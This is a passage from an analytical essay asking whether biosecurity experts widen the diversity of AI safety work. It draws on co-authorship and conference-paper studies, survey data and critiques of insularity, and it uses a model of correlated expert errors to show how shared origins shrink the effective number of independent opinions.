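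Some older institutions have published such doubts while taking money from organisations that worry about AI. The Federation of American Scientists held a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, paid for the meeting and helped organise it. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that some participants stressed that AI is lowering barriers, while others cautioned that tacit knowledge and unreliable biological data make its effect hard to measure. One participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models built in 2022.

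## What the cases mean for claims about diversity

It is hard to find anyone who says outright that biosecurity experts made AI safety more diverse. The closest statements come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which organised the 2025 statement on AI and biology. NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks* introduced the signatories as "leading experts in AI model development, bioscience research, and international peace and security". NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* called for engagement with "a diverse range of stakeholders". Both phrases describe who should deal with the risk, without claiming that AI safety used to be narrow and that biologists widened it.

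The claim that biosecurity specialists make AI risk work more diverse is true of some kinds of diversity and doubtful for others. Philosophers and computer scientists started the field, and it now includes virologists, doctors and a cell biologist. When the Federation of American Scientists brought experts together in June 2025, it also treated AI and biosecurity as two communities, each with its own way of defining and assessing risk. That would make a biosecurity specialist who takes up AI a newcomer. But Jonas Sandbrink, Cassidy Nelson and others had longtermist employers or funders before they published on AI.

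### Four kinds of diversity

Demographic diversity is variety in people's sex, ethnicity, age, nationality and social background. Disciplinary diversity is variety in what they studied and which methods they use. Institutional diversity is variety in who employs and funds them. Viewpoint diversity is variety in what they believe about facts, such as how much a chatbot helps an attacker, and about values, such as how much the far future matters.

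A community insider with biological training reliably adds only disciplinary diversity. Nelson brought medicine and public health to AI policy, and Sandbrink brought the study of infectious disease, but neither brought a new funder. The effect of such insiders on a group's demographic make-up varies from person to person.

Earlier jobs complicate this. Jaime Yassif and Tom Inglesby count as insiders, but both brought experience from institutions where few longtermists had worked. Conversely, if Damon Binder, a physicist by training, joined an AI panel as its biosecurity specialist, the panel would gain his knowledge of biosecurity but not a biologist's training.

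Diversity of viewpoint is the hardest kind to judge from a CV. 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts anonymously and introduced the results in *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (2024). Some identified as effective altruists and others did not. Their answers on AI, given about a year before they were published in *Anonymous answers*, differ sharply. One expert thought ChatGPT posed no threat at all and dismissed the worry about language models as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". Another feared that models would soon help attackers work out what they need to know, the question that stumps most of them. A third doubted that machine learning could master something as messy as biology the way it had mastered chess.

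The expert who dismissed chatbots was still worried about AI and, like Sandbrink, thought biological design tools could defeat the screening of DNA orders. Biosecurity experts evidently do not all bring the same opinion to AI risk work. But the interviews were anonymous, so nobody can check whether the effective altruists among the interviewees agreed with one another more than the rest did. That comparison would show whether insiders add diversity of viewpoint.

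### What researchers have measured

Ahmed and colleagues gave one of the fullest accounts of AI safety as a community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined how the community forms and produces knowledge through web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true.

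Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and chooses a career in AI risk. A biology student in the same group could have read the same book, taken the same careers advice and gone to work on pandemics. 80,000 Hours, one of the channels they studied, recommends work on both problems, so it has been recruiting for both fields. However, they aimed to describe a culture, not to count who belongs to it.

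Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, did count people. They wanted to know how far AI safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. They chose co-authorship over citations because it shows that people collaborated.

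In 83.1 per cent of the links, both authors were on the same side, a tendency network researchers call homophily. If two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. Safety researchers had 73.5 per cent of their links with one another, and ethics researchers had 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than either because a link between the two sides counts once in the total but counts against each side. The links between the two sides depend on very few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7 per cent.

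This is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers rarely co-author papers. It does not show that safety researchers are alike in other ways, and the network has no category for biosecurity. The two fields are also less separate than the headline figure suggests, because about half the authors in the network had used terms from both.

Silva and Oduro (2026) do include biological risk as a category in *Whose Safety?*. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 were mainly about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Eleven were about testing for dangerous capabilities, and one was mainly about biological risk.

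Silva and Oduro's count suggests that biological risk has hardly changed what the main technical conferences publish. They gave each paper a single main subject, though, so a paper on removing dangerous biology from a model's knowledge could easily sit under another heading. The count is much weaker evidence about biologists' wider influence on AI safety, because most of the biosecurity specialists went into policy work and they mostly publish elsewhere. RAND published its trial as a think-tank report, and Nelson wrote for ministers.

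Silva and Oduro focused mainly on race. Eight of the safety papers mentioned it in their titles or abstracts, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of the gap arises because their definitions placed most research on social bias under ethics. They also found that only 3 of 254 race-focused papers described racial harm in safety vocabulary, a result that does not depend on how they sorted the papers. These figures measure what researchers write about, and a field could study race more without changing who works in it, or the reverse.

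Their figures on method are more relevant to what biosecurity added. About 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements of models, and about 1 per cent studied people. In research on AI and biology, by contrast, RAND and Active Site both ran trials with human participants. Such trials are routine in medicine, but biologists did not necessarily bring them into AI safety, since none of the three researchers who led RAND's trial had trained in biology. Researchers from any field would probably have needed such trials to find out whether a chatbot helps a person do something.

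Hiring people from another discipline also does not guarantee that their colleagues will value its methods. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers tended to value research with human participants less than others did, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. Most respondents were found through one conference, and more than 90 per cent lived in North America or Europe, so the result may not hold for the whole field. Still, it suggests how a biologist could join an AI laboratory and have little influence on what counts as evidence there.

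None of these studies reports the demographic make-up of AI safety. The nearest substitute is the 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists. About 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white, and the average age was 32. Roughly three in ten of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, and many people in AI safety are not effective altruists.

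The survey's breakdown by cause covers respondents' opinions, not their jobs. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half of respondents wanted significant resources for each cause on the list. Biosecurity was a top priority for 15 per cent and a near-top priority for another 47 per cent, while AI risk was a top priority for 35 per cent. The published results do not give the sex or ethnicity of people who work on biosecurity, so they cannot show whether moving those people into AI would change that field's demographic make-up.

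Survey respondents who agreed with longtermist ideas tended to rate AI risk more highly, but their agreement was not strongly related to how they rated biosecurity. Effective altruists seem to support work on pandemics for a wider range of reasons than they support work on AI. This is a modest reason to expect even an insider from biosecurity to add some diversity of viewpoint. However, people who work on preventing extinction-level pandemics may be more longtermist than people who only rate the cause highly in a survey.

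### The charge of insularity

Critics worry that AI safety researchers are too much alike and spend too much time with one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small community, mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, in which funders and researchers share offices, friends and sometimes homes. It argues that such a group can mistake consensus for truth and concentrate on a few fashionable topics. Language researchers complained, for example, that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. The essay discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes partly from inside the network.

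David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at established conferences. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." If that attitude is widespread, the conference studies also miss many of the most insular researchers.

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) summarise a demographic version of the charge, that people who work on AI alignment are mostly highly educated white men from elite universities who cannot speak for everyone else. They present this as part of a public quarrel between two stereotyped camps, and argue that real opinions differ along many more lines. They also think a debate goes better when it has "surprising validators", people who support a position that their own group usually opposes. A weapons inspector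 with no link to effective altruism could be one for the claim that AI raises biological risk. Nelson and Sandbrink would find it harder, because a sceptic would expect them to agree with the claim.

Insularity does more damage where researchers seldom check one another's work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study that checked whether ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of their main claim. None of them did. The sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie did all the coding alone. Still, if such checks are rare, governments that want a second opinion have to ask more experts, and it matters how independent those experts are.

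Part of the overlap comes from a shortage of people. In a paper for the meeting in Washington, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists noted that few people can keep up with both AI and biology while both are moving so quickly. One of the anonymous experts in the 80,000 Hours interviews thought that only a small group worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on the combination. An official who wanted advice on it in 2023 would have kept meeting the same people even if no foundation had existed.

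Working with people one knows also has advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that hiring an acquaintance is much easier than checking a stranger. Britain's AI taskforce benefited in a similar way when it needed biological expertise within months. But officials who work this way may mistake one opinion repeated by several people for several independent opinions.

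### Why shared origins weaken agreement

Suppose several experts each estimate the chance that a language model would enable a novice to make a dangerous virus. If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel when an official averages the estimates. But if the experts all relied on the same flawed experiment, their estimates will all be too high or all be too low, and averaging will not remove the error.

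Let *r* be the average correlation between the experts' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Let *v* be the variance of one expert's error, a measure of its typical size. If *n* experts are equally reliable, the average of their estimates has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts has an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

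*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of opinions. It never exceeds 1/*r*, however many experts join the group. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived the result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and remarked on how low the limits tend to be.

With *r* at 0.3, 20 experts are worth about 3.0 independent ones. Ten more of the same kind raise the total only to about 3.1, and no number of additions would raise it past about 3.3. Ten experts from a separate group, whose errors are unrelated to the first group's, would add far more. Even if they correlate with one another at 0.3, they are worth about 2.7 independent experts, which brings the total to about 5.7.

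Real newcomers will usually fall between these extremes. The table shows what the same ten people add to the original 20 as their errors become less like the first group's.

| Correlation between the newcomers' errors and the original group's | Effective number of opinions among all 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.3, the same as within each group | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 5.7 |

An insider with biological training probably belongs in one of the middle rows. They have read different textbooks from the AI researchers but may share their funder, their colleagues and their assumptions about what terrorists want. Even a complete outsider is unlikely to belong in the bottom row, because everyone who works on the question reads the same few published trials.

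These totals assume that the official gives each group the best possible weight. In the bottom row, the ten newcomers get about 48 per cent of the weight, although they are only a third of the experts. If the official weighted every expert equally, the total would fall from 5.7 to about 5.3. Panels that add one or two outsiders and then take a vote will lose much more of the benefit.

The outsiders might also know less about AI. If their errors had twice the variance of the insiders' errors, the best-weighted total in the bottom row would be about 4.3, still well above the 3.1 from recruiting ten more insiders. Worse judges can be more useful than better ones if they make different mistakes, as long as they aren't too much worse.

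The value of 0.3 is illustrative, because nobody has measured *r* for experts on AI and biology. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.60 among magazine staff who forecast annual sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures cannot be used directly as *r*, because they are correlations between experts' judgements, which also agree when everyone is right, whereas *r* concerns only their errors. Policy advice is also seldom a number that an official can average.

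The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Ajeya Cotra said that her estimate of biological risk came largely from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, so a careful reader would not treat their estimates as independent. But people who absorbed an assumption from the same colleagues years ago may not know that they share a source.

Broomell and Budescu also modelled where such correlations come from. In their model, an expert's judgment combines weighted evidence with some random error. Two experts will agree more if their evidence overlaps or if they weigh it in the same way. Training in biology could therefore make someone more independent by supplying new evidence, such as experience of failed experiments, or by changing how much weight they give a chatbot's correct answer. A shared employer counteracts both effects, because colleagues share papers and argue until they weigh them alike.

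### Three replies

People may agree because they have all seen good evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information*, another paper on the mathematics of advice, deals with experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. If twenty people have read the same sound evidence, an official should believe what it supports, but because of the evidence itself, since the twentieth reader adds very little. The early research on chatbots fits this explanation badly, since several policy papers relied on one student experiment without a comparison group. The later British trial on planning fits it much better.

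Another reply is that biologists notice things that their AI colleagues miss, whoever pays them. One of the anonymous experts observed that people from technology have a long history of underestimating how hard it is to misuse biology. A community that hires biologists should make that mistake less often, even if it hires only those who already share its values. Sandbrink's work supports this reply, because he was an insider when he distinguished the risks of chatbots from those of biological design tools, and the distinction mattered for policy. The reply is weaker on questions where biological training gives no special insight, such as how many people want to cause a pandemic or how much to spend now on the far future. An insider biologist is likely to make the same errors as other insiders on those questions.

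The third reply is that insiders bring in outsiders. SecureBio, which had longtermist funding, recruited Seth Donoughe, who had no known tie to the community, and RAND brought in Gryphon Scientific's staff for a trial that found no significant benefit from chatbots. Both cases support this reply and are the clearest examples of longtermist funding that increased institutional as well as disciplinary diversity.

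However, an outsider who takes a job in the network, as Donoughe did, begins to read what its members read and to depend on the same funders. Their judgement may improve with experience but become less independent. Officials could preserve more of that independence by asking outside specialists for written estimates before they meet the insiders, and by continuing to consult some who never join.
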